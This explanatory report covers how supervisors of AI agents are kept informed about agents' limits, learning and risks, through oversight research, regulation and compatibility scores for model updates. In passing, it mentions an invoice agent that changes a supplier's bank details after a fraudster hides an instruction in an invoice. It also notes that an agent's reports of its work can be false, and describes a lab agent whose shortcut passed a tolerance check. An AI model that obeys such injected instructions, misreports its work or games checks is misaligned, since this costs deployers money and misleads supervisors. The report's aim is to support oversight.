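# Keeping the human supervisors of AI agents informed about learning, limits and risks

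## What supervisors of AI agents need to be told, and by whom

An AI agent is a software system that is given a goal and has some freedom in how to pursue it. It plans steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a database or an email account. Organisations that use agents generally make a person responsible for watching, correcting or approving the work, and this supervisor is often also the agent's user. Supervisors need to know what the agent can do, where it fails, what has changed since they last looked and what it has just done. They have to be told most of this, and some of it goes out of date without anyone noticing.

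People have long handed single actions over to machines, such as route-finding to a navigation app. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study from the research institute Data & Society, argues that people also give agents discretion over which procedure to follow. A supervisor therefore has to judge the agent's choice of procedure as well as the result.

In an invented example, a building-supplies wholesaler uses an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent reads each invoice, matches it with the order and the delivery note, emails the supplier about any discrepancy and schedules the payment. The software company that built the agent is its developer. The wholesaler, which put the agent to work, is the deployer. A clerk in the accounts department is the supervisor, and she can approve, correct or stop any payment before it goes out.

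Over one spring, the clerk needs to know three things about the agent. It often misreads credit notes in foreign currencies, which is a limitation. After she approved several invoices from one haulier without a delivery note, it stored a rule that this haulier does not need one. This is learning, which here means any change in the agent's behaviour, whether from use (adaptation) or from a new model supplied by the developer. At another company, a fraudster hid an instruction inside an invoice, and the same agent changed a supplier's bank details. This is a risk, because the same harm could happen at the clerk's company. She should respond to each differently, by checking foreign credit notes by hand, confirming or deleting the stored rule, and telephoning the supplier before accepting new bank details.

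No single party holds all three facts, so the information has to come through several channels. The developer has test results and hears from many customers. The wholesaler knows what the agent has permission to do and how many of its suppliers are abroad. Only the clerk sees which payments she had to correct. The rule about the haulier is in the agent's memory, where perhaps nobody has read it.

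| Channel | What it carries | In the accounts department |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation to supervisor | Known limits, changes, incidents, the supervisor's duties | A notice from the developer about foreign credit notes |
| Agent to supervisor | Plans, progress, doubts, requests for a decision, reports of finished work | A message that an invoice has no delivery note |
| Supervisor to agent and organisations | Corrections, error reports, questions | A corrected payment, and a report of the fault to the developer |
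| Records the agent did not write | Actions as the surrounding software registered them | An execution log of every email sent and payment scheduled |

Supervisors need the execution log as a separate source to check an agent's report of its work against, because the report can be false.

Governments have begun to specify what deployers should provide to supervisors. Under the framework for agents that Singapore published in January 2026, users should at least learn the agent's range of actions, its access to data and their own responsibilities, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners in *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework also recommends training. However, the baseline information covers only the agent's remit, so a clerk would learn nothing from it about credit notes. Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by Blue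 Note Logic, requires more of those who deploy high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system according to its instructions for use, and inform the provider where relevant. Supervisors may not benefit for some time, because an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to the law firm COBALT.

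### Why a pause button is not enough

Suppose the clerk has a button that stops the agent at any moment. To use it well, she must recognise that a payment is going wrong while there is still time to stop it, and that depends on what she already believes about the agent. Psychologists use the term mental model for a person's beliefs about what a system does well, where it fails and why. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, describes how a mental model directs a person's attention to the information that matters and lets them combine it into situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A clerk with a good model notices a foreign credit note that would otherwise look like any other line in the payment queue. She suspects that the agent has read money owed to the wholesaler as money owed by it, and realises that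 the sum will leave the account on Friday.

The mental model should produce calibrated reliance, which means relying on the agent where it is reliable and checking or overriding it where it is not. People can trust automation too much or too little, and *Trust in automation*, a research review by Lee and See, describes a case of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

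The same review distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A person may trust a system and still not use it, because they lack time or find it too much trouble to switch on. Lee and See also consider how precisely trust tracks differences in capability. The clerk's belief that the agent is "usually right" may be correct on average, but if she spreads her checks evenly over all invoices, she spends most of her effort on domestic invoices that don't need checking. Supervisors need to know where errors occur, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

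Watching an automatic system is a poor way to find out whether its decisions are right. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), which discusses process plants and flight decks. Its central irony is that designers install an automatic system because it does the work better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working well and to take over when it is not. If the rules of a decision can be written down in full, a computer applies them faster and to more variables than a person can follow, so nobody can verify each decision as it happens. If the computer decides because human judgement is not good enough, the operator has no firm basis for preferring another answer. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge concluded. A person can still judge at a higher level whether the decisions look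 acceptable.

Several of Bainbridge's observations bear directly on what to tell supervisors. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must suddenly take over from an automatic system hasn't had that time to prepare and acts on minimal information. People also forget theory taught in a classroom without practical exercises, because they have no framework to fit it into. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training that person.

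Her paper was short and argued mostly from studies of industrial operators, but later accident research is consistent with her argument. Endsley cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing and working with it correctly. The direct evidence on AI agents is more recent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the irony also applies to them, and that constant requests for approval and the loss of practised skill make it worse.

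### Four conditions of oversight

Passi and Singh generalize the pause-button problem, arguing that effective oversight of an agent has four conditions. Knowledge means adequately understanding the agent's capabilities, limits, controls and ways of failing. Observation means being able to see and interpret what the agent does, including its intermediate steps and assumptions. Control means being able to direct the work, for instance by limiting the agent's tools or forbidding certain actions. Intervention means stepping in early enough to pause or redirect the agent, undo its actions or shut it down. Intervention depends on the other conditions, since a supervisor who does not know what failure looks like, or cannot see it, has no reason to act.

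Their fieldwork included a computational biology laboratory whose members test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex perform ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies to compare their speed with a small light on and off. The laboratory's rule is to compute averages for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used only the fly with the most labelled data to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's mean speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance, and anyone who looked only at the output would have accepted it. The researchers found the shortcut when they reviewed the agent's steps, and they recognised it as a fault because they knew the rule.

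Supervisors may have access to an agent's steps and still be unable to follow them. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The raw record ran to 7,230 words. A supervisor who had to read that much for every answer might find it just as easy to look the answer up.

Passi and Singh found that developers of the agent systems they observed most often emphasized intervention, and sometimes control, while playing down knowledge and observation. They give practical reasons for this. A confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done, and letting users choose a level of autonomy is easier than explaining which new failures each level brings. The market also rewards agents that finish work smoothly more than agents whose work is easy to inspect.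 The finding is qualitative. They do not count products, and the cases they describe come from one laboratory. But it fits what companies say in public. For example, when OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that they were always in control by citing two forms of intervention: the agent would ask permission before consequential actions, and users could interrupt it at any point.

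*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) arrives at much the same requirement through a different framework, which splits oversight into monitoring and intervention. Among other things, a monitor must know the available interventions and their likely consequences. The clerk in the example should know, before she needs to pause the agent, whether pausing it also halts payments it has already sent to the bank. If it doesn't, the pause button gives her less control than it appears to. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), an agent that asks only after taking an irreversible action is notifying the supervisor, who no longer has any control.

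### Why one briefing goes out of date

A thorough briefing in January could tell the clerk everything she needs to know at the time, but by April the developer may have replaced the model, the agent has stored its rule about the haulier, and fraudsters have found the trick with hidden instructions. Endsley warns that users may not know that an AI system's logic and capabilities have changed, let alone revise their mental models to match. Endsley also cites research which found that people readily form highly inaccurate ideas of how an AI system works and keep them even when corrected.

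Unannounced changes are the hardest to catch. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that organisations repeat their tests when a new software version comes out. But an agent with lasting memory can start to behave differently without a new version. They give the hypothetical example of a command post where an agent maintains the picture of the situation from one watch to the next. The agent passes on its own inferences along with observations and does not mark which is which. The officer coming on duty cannot tell how far to trust the picture, and since nobody has changed the software, nothing prompts a new test. The clerk's haulier is a small civilian example of the same problem. Richard and colleagues conclude that supervisors' mental models need continuous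 updating, not just one-time training.

The remedy, often called "ongoing dialogue", involves more than repeating the briefing. Supervisors get a message when something relevant happens, such as a model update, a newly stored rule, an incident elsewhere, or a case near the edge of what the agent can handle. Information also flows the other way, so that the clerk's corrections reach people who can fix the fault and she hears what came of them. Chiou and Lee argue in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that a system should communicate its possible limitations in the moment. The usual practice is to showcase its performance on selected cases and leave the rest to a terms-of-use document. They add that information alone will not keep people in control. Too much of it tires them, and tired people hand both the work and the feeling of responsibility to the machine. Chiou and Lee's proposed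 criteria are preliminary, and they have not yet tested them with participants.

Keeping supervisors informed takes up their attention, which *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats as the scarce resource in any organisation that runs many agents. A dialogue meant to guide that attention would use it up if it reported every small change.

### Stable integration

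A deployer can measure whether the exchange works. An agent is in stable integration with its supervisors when their reliance on it continues to match its reliability as the agent changes, and when those changes cause only small, short disruptions.

The share of an agent's proposals that supervisors approve does not show how well informed the supervisors are. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when a system gets better and when approval becomes routine. Asking supervisors how well informed they feel is little better. Endsley reports a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness corresponded very poorly with objective measures.

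Two error rates come closer. Over-reliance is the share of the agent's wrong outputs that the supervisor lets through:

over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

Under-reliance is the share of its right outputs that the supervisor rejects or does again:

under-reliance = right outputs rejected or redone ÷ all right outputs

The deployer sets a limit for each rate and each kind of task. After any change in the agent, the deployer records how far the rates rise above their earlier level and how long they take to return to it. Integration is stable if the rates normally stay within their limits and any rise after a change stays below a set size and ends within a set time.

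An invented example from an accounts department shows what the measure detects. The agent handles 1,000 invoices a week and gets 20 wrong, nearly all of them foreign credit notes. The clerk knows this and catches 16, so over-reliance is 20 per cent and four wrong payments go out. Then the developer replaces the model. The new one also gets 20 wrong, but its errors are in partial deliveries. The clerk keeps checking credit notes and catches only five errors in the first week, which raises over-reliance to 75 per cent. The clerk catches nine in the second week and 16 again in the third. Over the first two weeks, 18 more wrong payments go out than would have under the old model, although the agent's accuracy stays at 98 per cent throughout. A notice on the first day that named partial deliveries might have prevented most of those extra payments.

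In those two weeks, the clerk lacked temporal specificity, Lee and See's term for the degree to which trust follows changes in capability over time. To measure it, someone other than the agent and the clerk must establish which outputs were right, usually by checking a sample in full. Richard and colleagues likewise argue that operators of military systems can calibrate their reliance only against a defined baseline of performance, but they leave open how to maintain that baseline when behaviour shifts during deployment. Under-reliance needs watching as closely as over-reliance, because a clerk who redoes every invoice by hand lets no errors through but gets no benefit from the agent.

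## Stating what an agent can and cannot do before it starts work

An accounts clerk who supervises an invoice agent needs to know, before it starts work, that it often misreads credit notes in foreign currencies. Someone at the software company may already know this, because testers record which documents the agent got wrong. But the clerk doesn't see the test records. The developer publishes a card describing the product, the wholesaler she works for turns the card into staff instructions, and a manager briefs her for her particular job. Each of them shortens and generalises, so the detail she needs may be lost before it reaches her.

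### From the developer's tests to the supervisor's desk

In a model card, a developer describes an AI model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A system card describes the whole product, including the tools and safeguards around the model. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, an agent's system card includes its autonomy, its behaviour and the risks of real-world use. Supervisors need this broader description because a model that reads invoices well can still do harm once it has access to the payment system.

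Suppose the developer tested the invoice agent on 5,000 documents, including 200 foreign credit notes. The agent got 92 of the credit notes wrong (46 per cent) and only 8 of the other 4,800 documents (about one in 600). The testers know about this difference, but the developer prints only the overall accuracy of 98 per cent on the card.

That figure depends on the developer's mix of documents. At a company where one document in five is a foreign credit note, the same agent would be right only about 91 per cent of the time. A deployer that had both error rates could calculate the figure for its own mix.

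More information is lost when the deployer writes instructions for its staff. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents widen the information gaps between the model's provider, the company that builds a system on the model, and the deployer. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warns in its framework for agents that deployers may find it hard to learn what information a bought-in agent relies on or what it infers from conversations. The wholesaler's IT department has seen one accuracy figure, so it can safely tell staff only that the agent can make mistakes and that they should check important payments.

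The last step is the briefing for the job, which easily turns into a list of permissions. IMDA describes the factsheets that the software company Workday gives to users of its recruitment agents, which list what an agent can and cannot do. The agent can compare candidates with the requirements of a job and send reminders to interviewers, but it cannot make hiring decisions or start changes to workers' records. These limits on the agent's authority are useful, but a recruiter can't learn from them which kinds of candidate the agent tends to misjudge. Workday does attach reasons and any noted uncertainties to individual recommendations.

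A workplace may be unprepared for an agent's limitations even when the developer has published them. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in its own office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and Anthropic published these failures in June 2025. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the office shop did much better. The same system then ran a shop at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A supervisor there who had read only the improved office results would have expected it to run the shop competently. The weakness depended partly on the customers, and no test in Anthropic's office could represent the customers at the *Journal*.

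### The parts of a usable statement

A limitation statement that the clerk can use gives the condition under which the agent fails, what the failure is, its consequences, how to spot it and what to do. "The system can make mistakes" is true of every agent, so it doesn't help her decide which documents to open first. For the foreign credit notes, a useful statement might read as follows.

| Part | What the clerk reads |
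|---|---|
| Condition | The document is a credit note in a foreign currency. |
| Failure | In almost half of these cases, the agent treats the credit as a bill. |
| Consequence | It schedules a payment to a supplier who in fact owes us money. The bank sends it on Friday. |
| How to spot it | The payment queue shows an amount to pay, but the document is headed "credit note" or its total is negative. |
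| What to do | Open every foreign credit note before approving it. If the agent has misread it, cancel the payment, enter the credit by hand and report the error. |

The wholesaler handles 1,000 documents a week. If its mix matches the developer's, about 40 of them are foreign credit notes, which contain about 18 of the week's 20 errors. The clerk can catch nearly all the errors by opening those 40. If she instead follows the advice to "check carefully" and opens 40 documents at random, she will find fewer than one error on average.

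*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes something close to the first two parts. Its "behaviour descriptions" are details of how an AI system performs on particular subgroups of cases. Developers would write them after testing their system repeatedly to work out what it has learned. The remaining parts need local knowledge. Only the wholesaler knows that its bank run is on Friday, and the clerk may know better than anyone what a misread credit note looks like in the queue.

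The hardest part to write is often how to spot the failure. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, one task was to label when a fly's leg is on the ground and when it is swinging through the air. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent passes data between them without allowing for this, every label can shift by one video frame, even though the code runs without errors and the graph looks plausible.

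To check quickly that the agent was plotting the right thing, the lead researcher looked at whether the traces of the left and right legs alternated, as they do when a fly walks. The traces may still alternate after a shift of one frame, so a statement of this limitation would need its own check. Whenever the analysis moves between the two languages, the supervisor could follow one numbered frame through the handover and confirm that both files give the same leg position for it. A general instruction to review the output would achieve little, because the output looks right.

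### What people can learn about an agent's errors

The credit-note statement is short because the agent's errors happen to follow a simple pattern. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how much this simplicity matters. They use the term error boundary for the conditions that separate the cases an AI system gets right from those it gets wrong. Formally, it is a function f that returns "true" when the system's recommendation is correct and "false" when it is wrong. A supervisor's mental model is another function, m, which returns "true" for the cases in which she trusts the system. She over-relies on the system where m is true and f is false, and under-relies on it where m is false and f is true.

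The researchers tested this with a game set on an assembly line. Boxes of different shapes, colours and sizes go past, and an AI system called Marvin recommends whether to label each one defective. The player can accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and computing earns nothing. The correct labels are random, so players cannot learn to judge boxes themselves and can only learn to recognise when Marvin is wrong.

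A companion paper, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues' *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), explains why players can't do well by trusting Marvin equally on every box. Marvin is right 80 per cent of the time at the start, so a player who always accepts earns on average 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents a box. A player who always computes also earns nothing, so players can profit only by knowing the error boundary.

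The researchers hired 25 online workers for each version of the game. Players generally improved with practice, but slowly, and they formed wrong theories along the way. One worker played a version in which Marvin failed on small circles. She first learned to override Marvin on small red circles. She then lost money on small blue ones, learned to override those, and made another mistake on a red one before she concluded that colour was irrelevant. Most of her wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds.

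Players earned more when Marvin failed under a single condition, such as "red and square", than when there were two alternatives, such as "red and square, or small and circle". They earned less as the number of visible features grew, because there were more possible patterns to rule out. But with the number of features held constant, players did better when a single condition had more parts. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. A briefing with one precise condition should therefore be easier to use than one with several loose ones.

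Randomness in Marvin's failures did more damage. In some versions, Marvin failed on only 85 or 70 per cent of the boxes that met the condition, and never on the others. This made Marvin harder to trust, but the share of players who found the right policy still grew over time. In another version, Marvin failed on 85 per cent of the boxes that met the condition and on 15 per cent of those that did not. The share of players who made the best choice in that version stayed close to half and barely improved.

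These results come from a simple task with immediate feedback, whereas the clerk may not discover a wrong payment for weeks. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who were not trying, which probably removed some who tried and failed to learn. Nobody briefed the players, so they learned by losing money. The study therefore shows which patterns people can pick up from experience. It is reasonable to infer that the same patterns are easier to convey in writing, but the study did not test this.

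### When failures are irregular

Many agents resemble the version of Marvin that fails on both sides of the boundary. An agent can succeed at a task once and fail when somebody words the request differently or runs it again. The laboratory team that Passi and Singh followed tests for both kinds of variation, because a single success shows only that the agent can sometimes complete the task. Nobody knows enough about such an agent to write a clean condition for when it will succeed or fail.

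The payoffs of the game suggest what a supervisor should do instead. Let g be what she gains by accepting a correct output unchecked, L what she loses by accepting a wrong one, both compared with checking, and p the chance that the output is wrong. Accepting is worthwhile on average only if

(1 − p) × g > p × L, which means p < g ÷ (g + L).

In the game the threshold is 4 ÷ 20, or 20 per cent. Suppose a check takes 2 euros' worth of the clerk's time and a typical wrong payment costs 200 euros. Her threshold is then 2 ÷ 200, or 1 per cent. With the regular agent, she should check foreign credit notes, which are wrong almost half the time, and accept the rest, which are wrong about once in 600 cases. If another agent also gets 98 per cent right but scatters its errors evenly, every document has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. That is above her threshold, so she should check them all, and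 the agent saves her no checking time.

A limitation statement for the irregular agent should include the fact that its failures have no known warning sign, its failure rate over repeated runs, and advice to the clerk to choose her checks by what an error would cost. If an error costs only 50 euros more than a check, the threshold for checking is almost 4 per cent, so she can let small payments through and check the large ones. If the agent's doubts about particular cases are reliable, she might be able to check even fewer.

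The deployer can also change the boundary. If the wholesaler sends every foreign credit note straight to a person, the clerk no longer has to remember that condition. Bansal and colleagues recommend choosing the system whose errors are less random when two are about equally accurate. They say that giving up a little accuracy may also be worthwhile if the person and the system then make better decisions together. A deployer may also prefer a rule that is broader than necessary but easy to remember, such as "open all credit notes". By the same arithmetic, this makes sense if more than 1 per cent of the extra documents are wrong.

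All of this is extrapolated from one simple game. *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper published in July 2026, notes that little earlier research has compared how different patterns of AI errors affect people who work with AI.

### Whether warnings change reliance

A statement is useful only if it changes what the supervisor does. Bansal and colleagues cite research from 2019 which found that interaction improves when a system sets the right expectations about what it can do and how well. They also cite findings that people have trouble interpreting statements of probability and even plain accuracy figures. This is a reason to give the clerk an instruction she doesn't have to interpret, such as "Open every foreign credit note", instead of a percentage.

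Explaining the technology is a poor substitute for stating what the agent can and cannot do. A briefing on how language models work would not prepare the clerk for credit notes. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* reports a large online study in which people played a game together with an AI agent and then answered questions about it. Those who won more often had better estimates of the agent's abilities. The study can't show whether better estimates led to more wins, since good players may simply be better judges. The paper concludes that people need to analyse how an agent behaves as well as understand the underlying technology.

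Experience with an agent can also weaken a general warning. Passi and Singh observe that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. If a clerk has read that the agent can make mistakes but sees it get 98 documents in 100 right, each correct document gives her another reason to stop checking. If the warning is about foreign credit notes, almost half of the ones she opens confirm it. Specific warnings should therefore stay effective longer than general ones, though the game did not test this prediction.

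### What the law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act covers most of the chain from developer to supervisor for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 13*, a consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, requires providers to give deployers instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. The instructions must include the expected level of accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. They must also cover foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, the measures for human oversight and, where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output. A provider that knew about the credit notes but stated only "98 per cent" would not meet these requirements.

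The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply the system in a way that lets the people who oversee it properly understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to appoint competent, trained overseers. It also requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives, before using a high-risk system at work, that the workers will be subject to it, but this notice need not mention any of the system's limitations.

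None of these three articles expressly requires the deployer to pass the provider's instructions on to the supervisor. A deployer could hardly train a supervisor properly without them, but it decides what form they take and how much detail to include. Some deployers do not see the task as theirs. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who helps organisations prepare for the Act lists "That is the vendor's job" among their misconceptions about Article 26.

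None of these duties applies yet. National Law Review reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moves the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* also gives that date for deployers' duties. Technical standards were also late. In December 2025 the Spanish regulator AESIA noted in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) that the European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still in development.

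Many agents will remain outside these rules even then. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, since that depends largely on the intended use. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be high-risk, but one that pays a wholesaler's suppliers probably would not. The researchers also argue that the Act's performance measures (accuracy, consistency and robustness) fit agents poorly, although robustness comes closest to capturing what can go wrong.

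Singapore's framework applies to agents specifically, but it is guidance. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) dates the current version to 20 May 2026. In the framework, IMDA distinguishes people who only interact with an agent, such as customers, from people who use agents in their own work. It says training for the second group should cover common failures, such as inventing facts or getting stuck in a loop after an error, and when to restrict the agent's use. IMDA also recommends refreshers on new features and common mistakes, and says overseers need enough subject expertise to evaluate the agent's actions.

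A clerk trained this way would at least know that agents sometimes follow outdated policies. But the failures IMDA gives as examples are common to agents in general. A deployer could follow the guidance and still never identify the conditions under which its own agent fails.

### How much developers disclose

Deployers can tell supervisors only what they know, and developers publish little about agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent agents. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, which made 240 entries across the 30 agents. They found no public information for 135 of these entries. The gaps were largest among agents for business workflows, where 66 per cent of the entries were empty, compared with 60 per cent for browser agents and 44 per cent for chat agents.

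Of the 30 agents Staufer and colleagues examined, only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards. Other developers published evaluations of the underlying model or nothing. Staufer and colleagues found no results from internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Claude Code had public information in all eight safety categories, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had it in one.

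The survey used only public documents, and vendors may tell paying customers more. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies responded with substantive comments. The survey covers agents from 2025, and developers have since released new ones. Its eight categories concern safety practices more than success at particular tasks, so full marks in all of them would not guarantee any information about credit notes.

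According to *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark score shows how an agent performed on a set of tasks, but not whether the agent documents its limits. The paper proposes rating each release from zero to seven stripes. A release can earn more than two only if evidence from actual runs shows that its safety features work. The team applied the scheme to 30 public code repositories using only code and documents. Seventeen received one stripe and one received two, while the evidence was not enough to settle the ratings of the other 12. Because the rule limited every repository in this test to two stripes, the low ratings are weak evidence about the agents' quality. The reasoning behind the rule is still sound, because a document can describe a safeguard that fails in use.

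IMDA advises deployers to require their suppliers to disclose what an agent can do. If a supplier does not offer adequate security and control features, the deployer should look for another product or narrow the agent's task. A deployer can also produce some of the missing evidence itself. Before the agent goes live, the wholesaler could run it on 40 old foreign credit notes, 40 partial deliveries and 40 ordinary invoices, and sort the errors by type. This would reveal that the agent fails on almost half of the credit notes. A test of this size would probably miss a fault that affects one document in 600, and the clerk would have to find it in use.

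## Explaining what changed when the underlying model is updated

A limitation statement describes one version of an agent. When the developer replaces the underlying model, the new one may fail on different cases, even if it is more accurate overall. A supervisor who still follows the old statement will then check the wrong cases. This happened to the invoice clerk when the agent's accuracy stayed at 98 per cent but its errors moved from foreign credit notes to partial deliveries.

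Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will be readmitted soon after discharge, so that she can offer them a costly support programme. Over a year she learns that she can trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98 per cent of the time instead of 95, but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. With 1,000 patients, the numbers might look like this.

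| Patients | Old version right | New version right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 elderly | 100 | 80 |
| 900 others | 850 | 900 |
| All 1,000 | 950 | 980 |

Suppose the doctor accepts every prediction about an elderly patient and works out the other 900 cases herself, without error. The old version's 50 wrong predictions are all among the cases she works out, so she accepts none of them. With the new version, she accepts 20 wrong predictions. A colleague who accepts every prediction goes from 50 errors to 20. The update helps the colleague but harms the doctor, because only she had learned where the old version was reliable.

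### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure how many of the old version's successes survive an update. Their compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility score = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

In the hospital, both versions are right about 80 elderly patients and 850 others, so the score is 930 ÷ 950, or 0.979. A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors, and a score of 0 means the new version fails wherever the old one succeeded.

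The overall score of 0.979 is the lowest possible for two versions with these accuracies, because all 20 of the new version's errors concern patients the old version got right. When a new version is this accurate, the overall score has to be close to 1, whether or not supervisors will be surprised by its errors. Separate scores by age group are more useful. The score is 1.00 for younger patients and 0.80 for elderly patients, for whom reliability has dropped from 100 to 80 per cent. A change notice therefore has to report results by group.

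An update notice should break results down by the groups supervisors use to decide what to trust. Bansal and colleagues also define compatibility with one person's mental model, which requires the new version to be right in every case where the old one was right and that person trusted it. For the doctor, only the elderly patients count. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, imagine a specialist in moles on the face who uses a system to recognise cancerous ones. An update raises the system's overall accuracy from 70 to 90 per cent but lowers its accuracy on faces to 60 per cent. Breaking the results down by age would not help her.

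Reporting by group has a precedent. Eyuboglu et al. (2024) compared commercial AI services before and after updates on separate slices of data. One of their examples is a newspaper whose image service gets worse on historic photos, which make up much of its archive.

### Penalising new errors during training

A developer can reduce the number of new errors while training the update. Training adjusts a model to make a number called the loss as small as possible. With the common log loss, each training case adds −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The old version plays no part in this calculation, so nothing in the training favours keeping its successes. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

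total loss = L + λ × D

The new model is trained to minimize L + λD, where L is the ordinary loss and λ is a weight the developer chooses. The dissonance D equals L for cases the old version got right and zero for cases it got wrong. If the new model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, its ordinary loss is 0.51. With λ set to 1, the case counts as 1.02 if the old version got it right and 0.51 if it did not, so training puts more emphasis on keeping the old successes. Bansal and colleagues also tried rewarding the new model for imitating the old one's outputs, but that can teach it the old mistakes too.

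*Updates in Human-AI Teams*, the full version of the study, tests the method on predictions of reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans. Developers could gain some compatibility with the earlier version with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy noticeably more. A developer may therefore have to choose between a version that makes fewer errors and one whose errors supervisors already know. Microsoft offers an open-source library for examining this choice and lists it alongside the paper.

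Martinez and colleagues gave extra weight to the kinds of case a particular user meets. This improved the trade-off by around 20 per cent on average and by more than 300 per cent for one user, but made it slightly worse for three of the ten users in one dataset. Those users were students whose answers the system had to predict, and nobody has shown the same gain for supervisors.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) has the same aim for image recognition, where a "negative flip" is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. According to the paper, such flips are most likely when developers add new categories. If the same holds for agents, supervisors who are told that the invoice agent can now handle customs forms also have a reason to retest it on ordinary invoices.

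A deployer that buys a finished agent cannot use any of these methods, but it can ask the developer for compatibility scores or measure them itself.

### A better AI that cost players money

Bansal and colleagues used their box-labelling game to test how an update affects people. Each game ran for 150 rounds, and at round 75 the researchers raised the AI's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent.

The researchers compared three kinds of update, each with a different group of players. In the first group, the AI's error boundary stayed the same. In the second, it became narrower. For example, an AI that had failed on blue squares might now fail only on small blue squares, so players could still trust it wherever they had before. In the third, the boundary moved and the AI made new errors, which made the update incompatible.

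Compared with keeping the old version, players earned more after a compatible update and less after the incompatible one, even though the incompatible update made their AI more accurate. Their earnings dropped after the incompatible update and levelled out once they had learned the new boundary.

The game's payoffs help explain the result. Someone who knew the error boundary perfectly could earn 3.2 cents a box before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 boxes, the update could earn such a player at most 15 cents more, which is less than the 16 cents lost by accepting a single wrong recommendation. An incompatible update may still be worthwhile eventually if errors do less harm or people use the new version for longer.

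The groups differed in the update they received, not in what they learned about it beforehand. The experiment therefore shows that an update can cause harm, but not how much of that harm a good notice would have prevented.

### How many old successes updates lose

In the same study, Bansal and colleagues measured how compatible classifiers are with their predecessors after ordinary retraining. They trained one classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000, and repeated this 500 times. The larger training set improved performance on every task, but compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for a simple statistical model (logistic regression) that predicts deaths in hospital, which got wrong 60 per cent of the cases its predecessor had got right.

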